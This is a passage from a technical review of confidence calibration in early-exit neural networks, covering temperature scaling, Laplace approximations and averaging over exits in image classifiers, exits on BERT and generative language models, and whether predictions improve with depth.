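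Aperstein and Apartsin set a threshold for each class at each exit. The threshold is the lowest confidence at which the exit's precision, the share of its predictions of that class that are right, stays above a chosen fraction of the full network's. Measuring a later exit's precision on all the held-out images would inflate it, because the easy ones would have left earlier. Aperstein and Apartsin therefore set the thresholds for exit 1 first, remove the images that would leave there, and use only the rest for exit 2, and so on.

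This remedy leaves less data for each step. The held-out set had about 500 images per class at the start and 200 to 300 after the first exit. Changing an early threshold also changes which images reach the later exits, so the developer has to set the later thresholds again.

The benefit is also uncertain. Aperstein and Apartsin tested the remedy only together with a training method that gives more weight to images likely to reach each exit. With 40% less computation than the full network, the two changes reduced the accuracy loss from 4.9 to 4.2 points when the heads also learned from the full network's probabilities (distillation), but increased it from 6.1 to 7.3 points without distillation.

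The same effect occurs with prediction sets. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (Habib and Shihab, 2026) calibrated the sets at each exit of several text classifiers to contain the true label 90% of the time. When the network chose its own exit, the sets it returned contained the true label only 81.4% of the time.

Habib and Shihab also construct a worst case. Each exit returns a single wrong label on a different tenth of the inputs and both possible labels on the rest, so each has 90% coverage. But a network that stops at the first single label makes all of its exits' mistakes, so with four exits its coverage is 60%.

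### A temperature for each exit

Temperature scaling, the simplest repair, divides an exit's logits z by a fitted number T before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 2 makes them 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The order of the classes doesn't change, so each exit's answer stays the same.

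Kubaty and colleagues freeze the trained multi-exit network and choose a separate temperature for each exit, to minimise the log loss on held-out images. They don't apply the distortions used in training to these images, so that they resemble the images the network will process in use.

*Calibration-Aided Edge Inference Offloading via Adaptive Model Partitioning of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) is an early application of calibration to multi-exit networks. A device classifies an image itself if the confidence at a side branch reaches a target, and otherwise sends it on for further processing. Before calibration, the branch's confidence exceeded its accuracy, so the device kept more images than it should have. Temperature scaling reduced the number it kept.

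In Kubaty and colleagues' tests, separate temperatures reduced the average ECE to 0.02 in MSDNet on CIFAR-100, in the vision transformer and in EfficientNet-B2. These figures measure each exit as a separate classifier, so they do not include the selection effect.

Meronen and colleagues measured the ECE only on the predictions the network returned after stopping. Temperature scaling improved their CIFAR-100 networks less, reducing the ECE to between 0.059 and 0.079. The selection effect may be part of the reason, although they tried only ten temperatures and trained their networks differently. On Caltech-256 the same procedure reduced the ECE to between 0.01 and 0.03, so the effect is not always large.

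More flexible corrections have not done much better. Kubaty and colleagues compared several on a ResNet-34 with 200 classes, whose exits had an average ECE of 0.13 before correction.

- Vector scaling, which fits a separate factor and offset for each class, reached 0.02, the same as temperature scaling.
- Matrix scaling, which lets every logit influence every other, raised the ECE to 0.19. At a quarter of the full computation, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 37.1%. With 200 classes the matrix has 40,000 entries per exit, so it probably overfitted the held-out images.
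- A small network that receives the five largest probabilities and predicts whether the exit is right reached 0.01.

A single temperature can correct the average error and still leave large errors for particular kinds of input. Suppose an exit is 90% confident on each of an equal number of cat and lynx images, and is right on 95% of the cats and 65% of the lynxes. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the fitted temperature lowers every confidence to 80%. The ECE is then zero, but the confidence is 15 points too low for cats and 15 points too high for lynxes. A temperature also can't distinguish a familiar image from a strange one if both produce the same logits.

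Temperature scaling also has little effect on which images exit early, as long as the thresholds depend only on how the images rank by confidence. With more than two classes it can change that ranking, but only as a side effect. In the CIFAR-100 networks of Meronen and colleagues, it changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Kubaty and colleagues give an example in which changing the temperature reverses which of two images has the higher confidence. The first image has class probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and the second has 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. With a temperature of 0.3, the first image's confidence rises from 0.45 to 0.59, while the second's rises from 0.40 to 0.77 because none of its other classes has a probability close to that of the top class.

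### Looking up the accuracy

A developer can also leave the probabilities unchanged and record how often predictions at each level of confidence were right. Mofakhami and colleagues sort the held-out predictions at each exit into 50 groups by confidence and store the accuracy of each group. When a new image arrives, the network finds the group that matches its confidence and stops if the stored accuracy reaches a target. The same target applies at every exit, so the developer doesn't have to search for separate thresholds. Because some groups contain few images, a second version first averages each prediction's result with those of the 150 predictions closest to it in confidence.

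On the eight-exit MSDNet with a target accuracy of 73%, stopping at a raw confidence of 0.73 gave 72.7% accuracy and used 2.43 layers on average. The smoothed lookup reached 74.0% with 3.02 layers. Temperature scaling did better than raw confidence but slightly worse than the lookup, and combining temperature scaling with the lookup gave the best results at most targets.

The lookup can correct errors of any shape, whereas a temperature can only scale the logits. The lookup still ignores the selection effect, because the stored accuracies come from all the held-out images. The network may also miss the target, because the last exit returns its answer however low its estimated accuracy. Mofakhami and colleagues add that the gains over raw confidence may not appear in underconfident networks.

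### A Gaussian over each head's weights

The repairs so far take the weights of each head as given, although the training data only partly determine them. A Bayesian method takes this into account by giving every possible set of weights θ a probability in light of the training data:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) · p(θ)

The first factor on the right measures how well the weights explain the training labels. The second, the prior, describes which weights are plausible before any data are seen, and usually favours small ones. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, so Meronen and colleagues keep the backbone fixed and apply the method only to the last linear layer of each head.

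They use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the exact distribution with a Gaussian:

θ ~ N(θ*, H⁻¹)

The centre θ* is the set of weights found by ordinary training, so the network needs no retraining. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the training loss (including the prior) curves around that point. For a single weight, a curvature of 25 gives a variance of 1/25 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1. The flatter the loss, the wider the range of plausible values for the weight.

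The full Hessian is too large to use. A head with 128 features and 100 classes has 12,900 weights, counting one constant per class, so its Hessian has about 166 million entries. Meronen and colleagues approximate the spread with two much smaller matrices, V for the features and U for the classes. The logits for an image with features φ then have the distribution

z ~ N(Wᵀφ, (φᵀVφ) U)

Here W holds the trained weights, and φ includes an extra 1 for the constants. The mean Wᵀφ is the vector of ordinary logits. The number φᵀVφ sets how widely the logits vary around this mean, and it is large when the features point in a direction that few training images covered. Two images with the same ordinary logits can therefore receive different confidences, which is impossible with temperature scaling.

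To turn this distribution into a prediction, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Before any image arrives, it draws 50 random vectors and multiplies each by a matrix derived from U.
2. For each image, it computes the ordinary logits and the square root of φᵀVφ.
3. It multiplies each stored vector by that square root and adds the result to the logits, which gives 50 versions of them.
4. It divides each version by the exit's temperature, applies the softmax and averages the 50 results.

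Averaging probabilities across samples reduces overconfidence. With two classes, if the ordinary logits differ by 3, the confidence is 95%. If the logits in three samples differ by 1, 3 and 5, the confidences are 73%, 95% and 99%, which average 89%. The low sample reduces the average more than the high one raises it, because no probability can exceed one.

Sampling must be cheap, or it would use up the computation that early exits save. With p features, c classes and n samples, Meronen and colleagues give these costs per image at each exit:

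naive cost = 2c²(n + 1) + c³/3 + 2p² + p − 1

efficient cost = 2cn + 2p² + 5p + 2

For 128 features, 100 classes and 50 samples, the naive version takes about 1.39 million operations and the efficient one about 43,000. The naive version treats the constants separately from the other weights, so the shape of the logits' distribution changes from image to image, and the network has to factorise a new c × c matrix each time. In the efficient version, only the overall spread changes, so the network factorises the matrix once, in advance.

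The efficient version added 0.1% to 0.4% to the computation on CIFAR-100 and at most 0.16% on the other two data sets. Dropout can also produce varied predictions, by randomly switching off parts of the last layer, but with 50 samples it would have added 3% to 9% on CIFAR-100.

### Averaging over the exits

Meronen and colleagues also combine the predictions of different exits. By the time exit k has run, the predictions of all earlier exits are available at no extra cost. The network returns their weighted average:

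pₖ^ens(y | x) = Σₘ wₘ pₘ(y | x) / Σₘ wₘ, with m running from 1 to k

The weight wₘ is the computation needed to reach exit m, so later and usually more accurate exits count for more. In the small CIFAR-100 network, the first three exits require 6.86, 14.35 and 26.13 million operations, so their shares of the average at exit 3 are 14%, 30% and 55%. If these exits give the label "tiger" probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, averaging lowers the confidence at exit 3 from 0.8 to 0.56, and the image may continue to the next exit. The averaging added at most 0.002% to the computation.

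An average of the exits' predictions is never more confident than the most confident exit. This helps when the exits are overconfident, but it can make well-calibrated exits underconfident.

Each exit has two settings, the temperature and the variance of the prior. Meronen and colleagues try ten values of each and keep the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out images. When they also average over exits, they tune the exits in order, because the settings of exit 1 affect every later average.

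### What each repair contributes

The table shows the ECE of the returned predictions, averaged over budgets, for the nine networks that Meronen and colleagues trained. "Both" combines the Laplace approximation with averaging over exits. "Laplace" and "Both" include a tuned temperature and prior variance, though the prior variance may not have been tuned for every Caltech-256 network.

| Network | Untreated | Temperature | Laplace | Averaging | Averaging and temperature | Both |
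|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small | 0.182 | 0.079 | 0.073 | 0.080 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-100, medium | 0.190 | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| CIFAR-100, large | 0.178 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| ImageNet, small | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| ImageNet, medium | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| ImageNet, large | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
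| Caltech-256, small | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Caltech-256, medium | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Caltech-256, large | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

On CIFAR-100 the full method works best, and in the small network it reduces the ECE from 0.182 to 0.017. On Caltech-256, where the untreated networks are just as overconfident, temperature scaling alone gives the lowest ECE at every size. On ImageNet the Laplace approximation alone does best, but the untreated networks have little calibration error to begin with. Averaging over exits raises the ECE of the small ImageNet network from 0.019 to 0.055, probably because it makes nearly calibrated predictions underconfident.

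The Laplace approximation adds little once a network has both averaging and temperature scaling, so a developer could get most of the benefit from those two simpler repairs. On CIFAR-100 it lowers the ECE a little further, but the log loss hardly changes. The loss is 1.133 with or without it in the small network, 0.944 against 0.941 in the medium one and 0.885 against 0.886 in the large one. On Caltech-256 it makes both measures slightly worse.

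Averaging also accounts for nearly all the gain in accuracy. In the large CIFAR-100 network, it raised accuracy from 75.4% to 76.3%, and adding the Laplace approximation did not change that figure. The Laplace approximation alone gave 75.3%. Averaging added 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.9 to 1.3 on Caltech-256.

The Laplace approximation did less well when Mofakhami and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100. It stopped earliest of all the methods, and its accuracy fell below most of the targets. But they drew only one sample per prediction, which leaves out the averaging that reduces overconfidence, and they kept the default temperature and prior variance. Their result shows that the method needs several samples or careful tuning, but they didn't test the version that Meronen and colleagues recommend.

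### Better stopping or better predictions?

A treated network can become more accurate because its exits predict better or because images stop at better exits. To separate the two effects, Meronen and colleagues used the fully treated network to choose the exit for each CIFAR-100 image, but took the prediction from the untreated network at that exit.

| Network | Measure | Untreated | Treated stopping, untreated predictions | Fully treated |
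|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Accuracy | 69.25% | 69.33% | 69.84% |
| | ECE | 0.182 | 0.108 | 0.017 |
| Medium | Accuracy | 74.12% | 74.51% | 74.99% |
| | ECE | 0.190 | 0.168 | 0.026 |
| Large | Accuracy | 75.36% | 75.72% | 76.34% |
| | ECE | 0.178 | 0.162 | 0.025 |

Better stopping accounts for a little under half of the accuracy gain in the medium network, more than a third in the large one and about a seventh in the small one. It also lowers the ECE because it changes which images leave at each exit, though it doesn't change the predictions made there. Most of the improvement in ECE comes from the new predictions.

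These gains in stopping come from the whole treatment, including the average over exits, and better calibration alone may not improve stopping. Meronen and colleagues also warn that the experiment can count a good decision as a bad one. This happens when the treated network stops at an exit where its own answer is right but the untreated network's answer is wrong.

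## How are exits attached to language models, and how far can their confidences be trusted?

Language models take two main forms. Encoder models read a whole text and give one answer about it, such as whether a review is positive, so an exit on an encoder works much like an exit on an image classifier. Generative models write text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An exit on a generative model selects from tens of thousands of tokens, and a mistake can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

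### Heads on BERT

BERT is a transformer encoder with 12 layers in its base version and 24 in its large one. It adds a marker token to the start of every text, and a linear head turns this token's final vector into class scores. Fine-tuning adapts BERT to a task by training the head and the pretrained layers together on labelled examples.

In *DeeBERT*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020) put a linear head after every layer of BERT. They first fine-tuned BERT with only its last head, then froze both and trained the other heads. The network stops at the first head whose entropy falls below a threshold shared by all heads. With two classes, an entropy threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a confidence of about 95%.

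One of their tasks was SST-2, in which the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The full BERT-base reached 93.6% accuracy. A strict threshold cut running time by 21% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while a looser one cut running time by 40% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Accuracy fell more on MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Cutting running time by 25% lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and cutting it by 37% lowered accuracy by 3.9 points.

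Freezing the backbone protects the last head but weakens the early ones, as it does in image networks. *BERxiT* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2021) therefore alternated between training steps for the last head alone and steps for all the heads together. On SST-2, the resulting network kept 98% of BERT-base's score while running 65% fewer layers.

Pretraining also limits the early heads, because it trains only the last layer to produce an output. When the same group cut BERT-large to 12 layers, the same number as BERT-base, and fine-tuned each model with a single head, BERT-base did better by 5.9 points on one task and 4.0 on another. A more complex head can help. *ACL* (2026), a fine-tuning method for BERT, gives each exit a small self-attention layer, so the head can draw on every token instead of only the marker token.

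### Stopping when the heads agree

A network can become more confident but less accurate at later exits. *BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports this in ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer. On MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, the entropy of its predictions kept falling with depth, but its error rate rose after the tenth layer.

The PABEE method decides when to stop by counting how many heads in a row give the same answer as the head before, rather than by using the confidence of any single head. The count returns to zero when the answer changes, and the network stops when the count reaches a chosen patience t. If the first four heads answer positive, negative, negative and negative, a network with a patience of 2 stops at the fourth.

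With a patience of 6, PABEE ran ALBERT 1.57 times as fast and raised its average score on eight language tasks from 84.4 to 85.1. It ran BERT-base 1.62 times as fast but reduced its accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 83.6%. DeeBERT reached 80.7% at about the same speed in this comparison, although differences in how the heads were trained may explain part of the gap.

Zhou and colleagues also derived a condition under which patience improves accuracy on a two-class task. Suppose that the network has n heads, that each early head is wrong with probability q and that the last is wrong with probability p. Patience then helps if

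n − t < (1/(2q))ᵗ · (p/q) − p

For 12 heads, q = 0.2 and p = 0.1, the condition holds when t is at least 4. The power of t suggests that the derivation assumes the heads' errors are independent, which is doubtful. In DeeBERT, different layers tended to make the same predictions, and combining them brought no significant improvement.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when there are few classes. With two classes, any two wrong heads give the same answer, whereas with 100 they may well differ. Patience also limits the speedup. Six agreements in a row require at least seven heads, so a 12-layer network with a patience of 6 can run at most 12/7 (about 1.7) times as fast.

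### When the answer is a number

Some language tasks call for a number instead of a class. In STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. Each head outputs a single value, such as 3.8, and no class probabilities. Without those, the largest probability, the gap between the top two and the entropy can't be calculated, so DeeBERT's stopping rule can't be used.

PABEE still works because it uses only the heads' answers. Two successive heads agree if their values differ by less than a tolerance τ. With a tolerance of 0.2 and a patience of 2, a network whose heads output 2.9, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 stops at the fourth. The paper's formula omits the absolute value, without which any drop between two heads would count as agreement. On STS-B, PABEE raised ALBERT's score from 89.5 to 90.1 and lowered BERT-base's from 88.9 to 88.7. But agreement shows only that the answer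 has stopped changing, so the heads could all settle on 3.8 when the right rating is 2.

BERxiT instead learns to estimate the error. A small module, shared by all the layers, computes a certainty u from the marker token's vector h:

u = σ(c · h + b)

Here c and b are fitted weights, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the squared difference between u and a target. For a head that outputs a number ŷ when the truth is y, the target is

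1 − tanh(|ŷ − y|)

In regression, the target for u is 1 for a perfect answer, 0.54 for an error of half a point and 0.24 for an error of one point. The network stops when u exceeds a threshold. In classification, the target is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so u estimates the probability that the head is right. In regression, u has no such direct meaning, and it doesn't give the user a range for the true value as an interval would.

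On STS-B, BERxiT kept 99% of the full model's score while exiting at layer 5.4 on average, compared with 5.7 for PABEE. At 98% of the score, the averages were 4.6 and 5.0. The advantage is small, and Xin and colleagues estimated PABEE's figures from published graphs. Stopping every input at the same layer did nearly as well over much of the range, because the heads came close to their best scores early.

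### What an encoder's confidence reflects

An early head's confidence can depend on superficial features such as shared wording. In two paraphrase-recognition tasks, Xin and colleagues compared each head's confidence with the BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences two sentences share. The correlation was strongest in the layers where accuracy first began to rise, the fourth and fifth in one task and the second and third in the other. When the wording overlapped more, heads in these layers were more confident in judging that two sentences had the same meaning and less confident in judging that the meanings differed. The correlation weakened in deeper layers. An early exit's confidence may therefore be least reliable on sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning.

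*The Right Tool for the Job* (Schwartz, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020) applied temperature scaling to four heads on BERT-large and exited at the first head whose largest probability exceeded a threshold. When classifying news articles by topic, the network stayed within 0.5% of the full model's accuracy in about a fifth of the time. With two classes, temperature scaling keeps inputs in the same order of confidence at each head, so on the paper's sentiment tasks it could affect only how a single threshold applied across the heads.

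They also calculated the results of a perfect stopping rule, which would always pick the first head with the right answer. It would beat the full model by 1.8% on the news articles and 6.9% on MNLI, while running four to six times as fast. This gap overstates what a better confidence score could achieve, because with only three or four classes, early heads are sometimes right by luck, and no score can identify lucky guesses.

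A more recent method, *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025), tries to correct overconfidence before the network stops. It trains a second network to rate how reliable an exit's class probabilities are. The model stops when the product of confidence and reliability exceeds a threshold, so a confidence of 0.95 with a reliability of 0.6 gives a product of 0.57. The method adjusts the threshold as inputs arrive, without labels, using a reward that rises with the product and falls with each layer used. On a range of language and vision-language tasks, it ran 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as the full model and lost less than 2% in performance.

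Bajpai and Hanawal treat g as an estimate of the probability that the answer is right, but their training loss doesn't require g to be one. The loss pushes g down most strongly on inputs with a high loss, and requires g to reach 0.5 on a chosen share of all inputs, which need not match the exit's accuracy. The product can therefore be a good score for deciding when to stop without being a calibrated confidence for a user.

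Most of this work on encoders reports accuracy and speed. These results show whether confidence is a good signal for when to stop, but not whether it is calibrated.

### Reading a layer through the shared output

A generative model already has a head on its last layer, called the unembedding, which turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The simplest way to add an exit is to apply this head to an earlier layer. It seems reasonable because each layer of a transformer adds a correction to a running vector, so the vector at layer ℓ is an unfinished version of the final one:

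final logits = LayerNorm(h_ℓ + later corrections) · W

early logits = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) · W

Here h_ℓ is the running vector, LayerNorm rescales it, and W is the unembedding. This reading, called the logit lens, leaves out the corrections made by later layers and needs no training.

The results can be misleading. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top prediction at more than half the layers was often the token just read rather than a plausible next one. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the raw readings also systematically favoured some tokens. Averaged over many texts, the token probabilities in these readings differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the tokens the model favours typically received 16 to 32 times too little probability.

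Belrose and colleagues give two reasons why raw readings can be unreliable. The corrections made by later layers may not average to zero, in which case leaving them out shifts every prediction in the same direction. Layers also represent the same information in different coordinates, and the unembedding fits only the last layer's coordinates. The confidence from a raw reading can therefore be wrong even if the layer contains the right answer.

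Their remedy, the tuned lens, fits a matrix A and an offset b for each layer while the model stays frozen:

early logits = LayerNorm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) · W

The tuned lens is trained to match the final layer's probabilities as closely as possible. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, it predicted the next token better than the raw reading at every layer. It is also much smaller than a separate head. In a model with vectors of 1,536 numbers and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, its matrix has about 2.4 million entries, compared with 230 million for a new unembedding.

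Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, measured how much of the matrix is necessary. He read layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers, and counted a token as acceptable if it was among the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the full model's probability. Raw readings were acceptable at most 1.4% of the time. Rotating the vectors raised this to 5–10%, depending on the kind of text, and rescaling them by a single factor as well raised it to 35–47%. A full matrix reached 61–78%. Replacing it with a small neural network gained less than one percentage point, so the remaining errors probably reflect what the model has not yet computed at that depth.

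An exit trained to match the full model's output predicts that output rather than the correct answer, so if the full model is overconfident, the exit will be too.

### Which layers are best calibrated

Multiple-choice questions are the task for generative models that most resembles image classification, because the model answers with a single token and there are only a few options. Ej Zhou, Caiqi Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such questions to measure calibration by layer in *Beyond the Final Layer: Intermediate Representations for Better Multilingual Calibration in Large Language Models*. They tested eight families of models on MMMLU, a set of exam questions in 15 languages, and Belebele, a reading test in 122.

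At the last layer, LLaMA3 with 8 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.046 on the exam questions in English and an average of 0.231 on those in other languages. It was underconfident in most of the other languages, while Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in all languages, including English. LLaMA3's calibration improved steadily with depth in English, but in most other languages it was best in the last quarter of the network and then worsened towards the final layer. Ej Zhou and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialise in English output. This fits the pattern, but they did not test it by changing the training.

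They then took the confidence from the better-calibrated layers. The table shows results on separate MMMLU questions. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Source of the confidence | LLaMA3 ECE | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.641 | 0.244 | 0.683 |
| Last layer with temperature | 0.234 | 0.641 | 0.154 | 0.683 |
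| Best single layer | 0.143 | 0.714 | 0.176 | 0.667 |
| Average of the better layers | 0.118 | 0.739 | 0.131 | 0.686 |
| Average, with layers chosen for each language | 0.060 | 0.729 | 0.114 | 0.684 |
| The same with temperature | 0.043 | 0.734 | 0.049 | 0.685 |

A single temperature for all languages didn't help LLaMA3, whose errors vary from language to language. In Aya, the intermediate layers improved the expected calibration error but hardly changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

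These are not measurements of early exits, because the answer always came from the last layer, and the confidence at an earlier layer was the probability that layer gave to the same answer. Suppose the last layer answers B, while layer 28 gives B a probability of 0.35 and C a probability of 0.50. The recorded confidence is 0.35, but an exit at layer 28 would return C with a confidence of 0.50. The method can improve the confidence a user sees, but it saves no computation, because every layer has to run. The readings also used the raw unembedding, so they have the biases that Belrose and colleagues described.

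The same pattern appeared when LLaMA3 wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. Choosing layers for each language on a separate set of problems lowered the average ECE from 0.354 to 0.191, but ECE for English rose from 0.148 to 0.181. On open-ended factual questions, the average fell less, from 0.244 to 0.208, and ECE for English rose again.

How a model was trained also affects the confidences at its last layer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that ordinary next-token training should produce calibrated answers whenever the model can easily predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. The argument does not cover models later trained with reinforcement learning. It also does not hold when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the answer then depends on text that does not exist when the question arrives.

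*DiCal* (2026) attributes the overconfidence of such further-trained models to changes in their intermediate predictions as well as in their final output. It uses the original pretrained model as a reference, finds the layer where the predictions diverge most, and fits a single temperature without labelled answers. A translator or threshold fitted before further training may therefore need checking afterwards. Belrose and colleagues found that translators for LLaMA still worked well on Vicuna, a chat model made from it, but they measured agreement with Vicuna's final output, not calibration.

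### What a skipped layer leaves missing

Unlike an image classifier, a generative language model can't discard all its intermediate results after each output, because at every layer each new token draws on stored vectors, called keys and values, from all the earlier tokens. If the fifth token exits at layer 12 of 24, the model doesn't compute that token's keys and values for layers 13 to 24. They are then missing if the sixth token needs the full network.

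The usual solution, which *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* also uses, passes the vector from the exit layer through the key and value matrices of the skipped layers. This takes little compute, but the resulting keys and values only approximate those the full computation would have stored. Kaplan reports that when every token exited at half depth, the errors built up over long responses and lowered rated quality by about one point. Occasionally running the most recent tokens through the whole network recovered much of the loss.

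Checking the confidence can also take a lot of compute. A head on BERT uses very little compared with a layer, but a generative model has to score its entire vocabulary at each exit. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one check takes as much compute as 9.2 layers, or 38% of the network. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it takes as much as 2.4 layers, or 8.5%. More than one exit is therefore rarely worthwhile.

Kaplan looked for a signal that takes less compute. The change between neighbouring layers had almost no relation to whether a token was acceptable. A linear classifier on the running vector, similar to BERxiT's module, had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.75, compared with 0.78 to 0.85 for confidence computed from the whole vocabulary. Choosing between the largest probability, the top-two gap and the entropy made a difference of only about two percentage points. Valade had found entropy best, and *Accelerating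 Large Language Model Inference with Self-Supervised Early Exits* (2024) reports that entropy tended to work better in larger models. Those comparisons used exact agreement with the full model, a stricter criterion than Kaplan's.

### Errors that accumulate

Kaplan also tested whether a model could skip the confidence check and take every token from layer 12 of 24. He measured the resulting text's perplexity under the full model, which is low when each token is probable given the ones before it. The full model's own text had a perplexity of 1.70, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 59%. The text from layer 12 had a perplexity of 178, or a probability of about 0.6%, and typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens.

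If 70% of the early tokens are acceptable and the errors are independent, the chance of eight acceptable tokens in a row is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. Errors also make later errors more likely, because the reading was fitted to text from the full model and becomes less reliable as the output drifts away from such text. When Kaplan refitted the reading on the model's own degenerate output, the perplexity fell from 178 to 16.0, but the text still lost coherence after about nine tokens.

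Running the full network on every second or fourth token gave a perplexity of 14.4 with half the full computation. Using confidence to choose which tokens to run through the full network gave 3.2 with the same amount of computation. The confidences therefore help identify where the early answer is safe, though they are far from perfect. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a threshold of 0.85 gave estimated speedups of 1.13 to 1.38, depending on the text, and a test on a laptop was within 2% of the estimates.

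An early mistake in generated text changes the inputs to every later exit, whereas in image classification it affects only one image. The held-out text on which a developer calibrated the exits therefore no longer resembles their inputs. This problem adds to the selection effect, and calibrating on the full model's text cannot reveal it.

### One threshold, different kinds of text

The same confidence measure can need different thresholds for different uses. For each kind of text, Kaplan looked for the lowest threshold at which 90% of the early tokens were acceptable. The table gives some results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the exit at layer 14 of 28.

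| Text | Threshold | Tokens leaving early | Tokens leaving early at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.30 | 96.4% | 50.4% |
| Extracting facts from news | 0.62 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Customer service replies | 0.70 | 56.8% | 21.8% |
| Explanations in English | 0.89 | 21.8% | 9.1% |
| Python functions | 0.93 | 29.3% | 18.2% |
| Explanations in Chinese | 0.98 | 7.6% | 7.6% |

The 90% requirement applies to the average over all tokens above the threshold, so a threshold of 0.30 does not mean that tokens with 30% confidence are acceptable 90% of the time. Most of the tokens above the threshold in arithmetic problems have much higher confidence. In the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, only 32% of the least confident tenth of early arithmetic tokens were acceptable, compared with 99% of the most confident tenth. For English explanations, the figures were 6% and 92%.

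The English and Chinese explanations cover the same topics, so language seems to account for the difference, although no native speaker checked the Chinese prompts. Ej Zhou and colleagues also found worse calibration outside English, but they measured it at the last layer and against the correct answers. Kaplan's thresholds measure agreement with the full model, so the two findings may have different causes.

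Arithmetic appears to be the safest kind of text in the table, and it is the only kind whose answers Kaplan could check. He gave three models 60 new problems each, with an exit at half depth.

| Model | Right answers, full model | With a threshold of 0.7 | With a threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 40 |

With a threshold of 0.7, Qwen2.5-7B had its highest share of acceptable tokens, 87.4%, on arithmetic, yet it got 48 of the 60 problems wrong. When asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, it began with a plausible explanation, then gave the distance as 1,000 miles and started repeating itself.

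A response has about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five contain the answer. If all five are wrong and the rest are fine, 97.5% of the tokens are acceptable. The criterion is also lenient at those five positions, because several digits may be plausible just before the model writes one. A wrong date or name in an explanation would be just as hard to detect from token averages, so Kaplan recommends testing every early-exit system on some text with answers that can be checked.

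## Does the prediction for a single input always improve with depth?

Deeper exits are usually more accurate on average, but they are often wrong on inputs that an earlier exit got right. In anytime prediction, a later deadline can therefore lead to a worse answer.

### Two kinds of monotonicity

A network has marginal monotonicity if the quality of its predictions, averaged over inputs, never falls from one exit to the next. It has conditional monotonicity if the quality never falls for any single input. Conditional monotonicity implies marginal monotonicity, because an average can't fall if none of its terms does, but the reverse is not true. Suppose the first exit classifies 60 of 100 images correctly. The second exit classifies 20 of the other 40 correctly but misclassifies 10 of the original 60. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but stopping at the first exit would have given better predictions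 for those 10 images.

The classical definition of an anytime algorithm requires the conditional property. *Pyramid MoA* (2026), which describes a system that passes difficult questions from a smaller language model to a larger one, requires only the marginal property. It argues that no system of language models that sample their answers randomly can have the conditional property, because a 70-billion-parameter model may fail on a question that an 8-billion-parameter model answers correctly. The problem also occurs without randomness, since multi-exit image networks give the same output every time and still lose correct answers at later exits.

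Even marginal monotonicity can hold for one measure of quality and fail for another. Püttschneider and colleagues trained ResNets with 18, 36 and 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on test images rose steeply over the first exits and then levelled off. The average log loss fell and then rose, and no network had its lowest test loss at the final layer. On the images that the networks misclassified, deeper exits assigned more and more confidence to the wrong label.

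The measures can diverge even with only two images. If an early exit gives the true labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average probability is 0.5 and the average log loss is 0.71. If a later exit gives them 0.99 and 0.05, the average probability rises to 0.52, but the average log loss more than doubles, to 1.50. With two classes, each exit gets one image right, so accuracy is 50% at both.

### Overthinking

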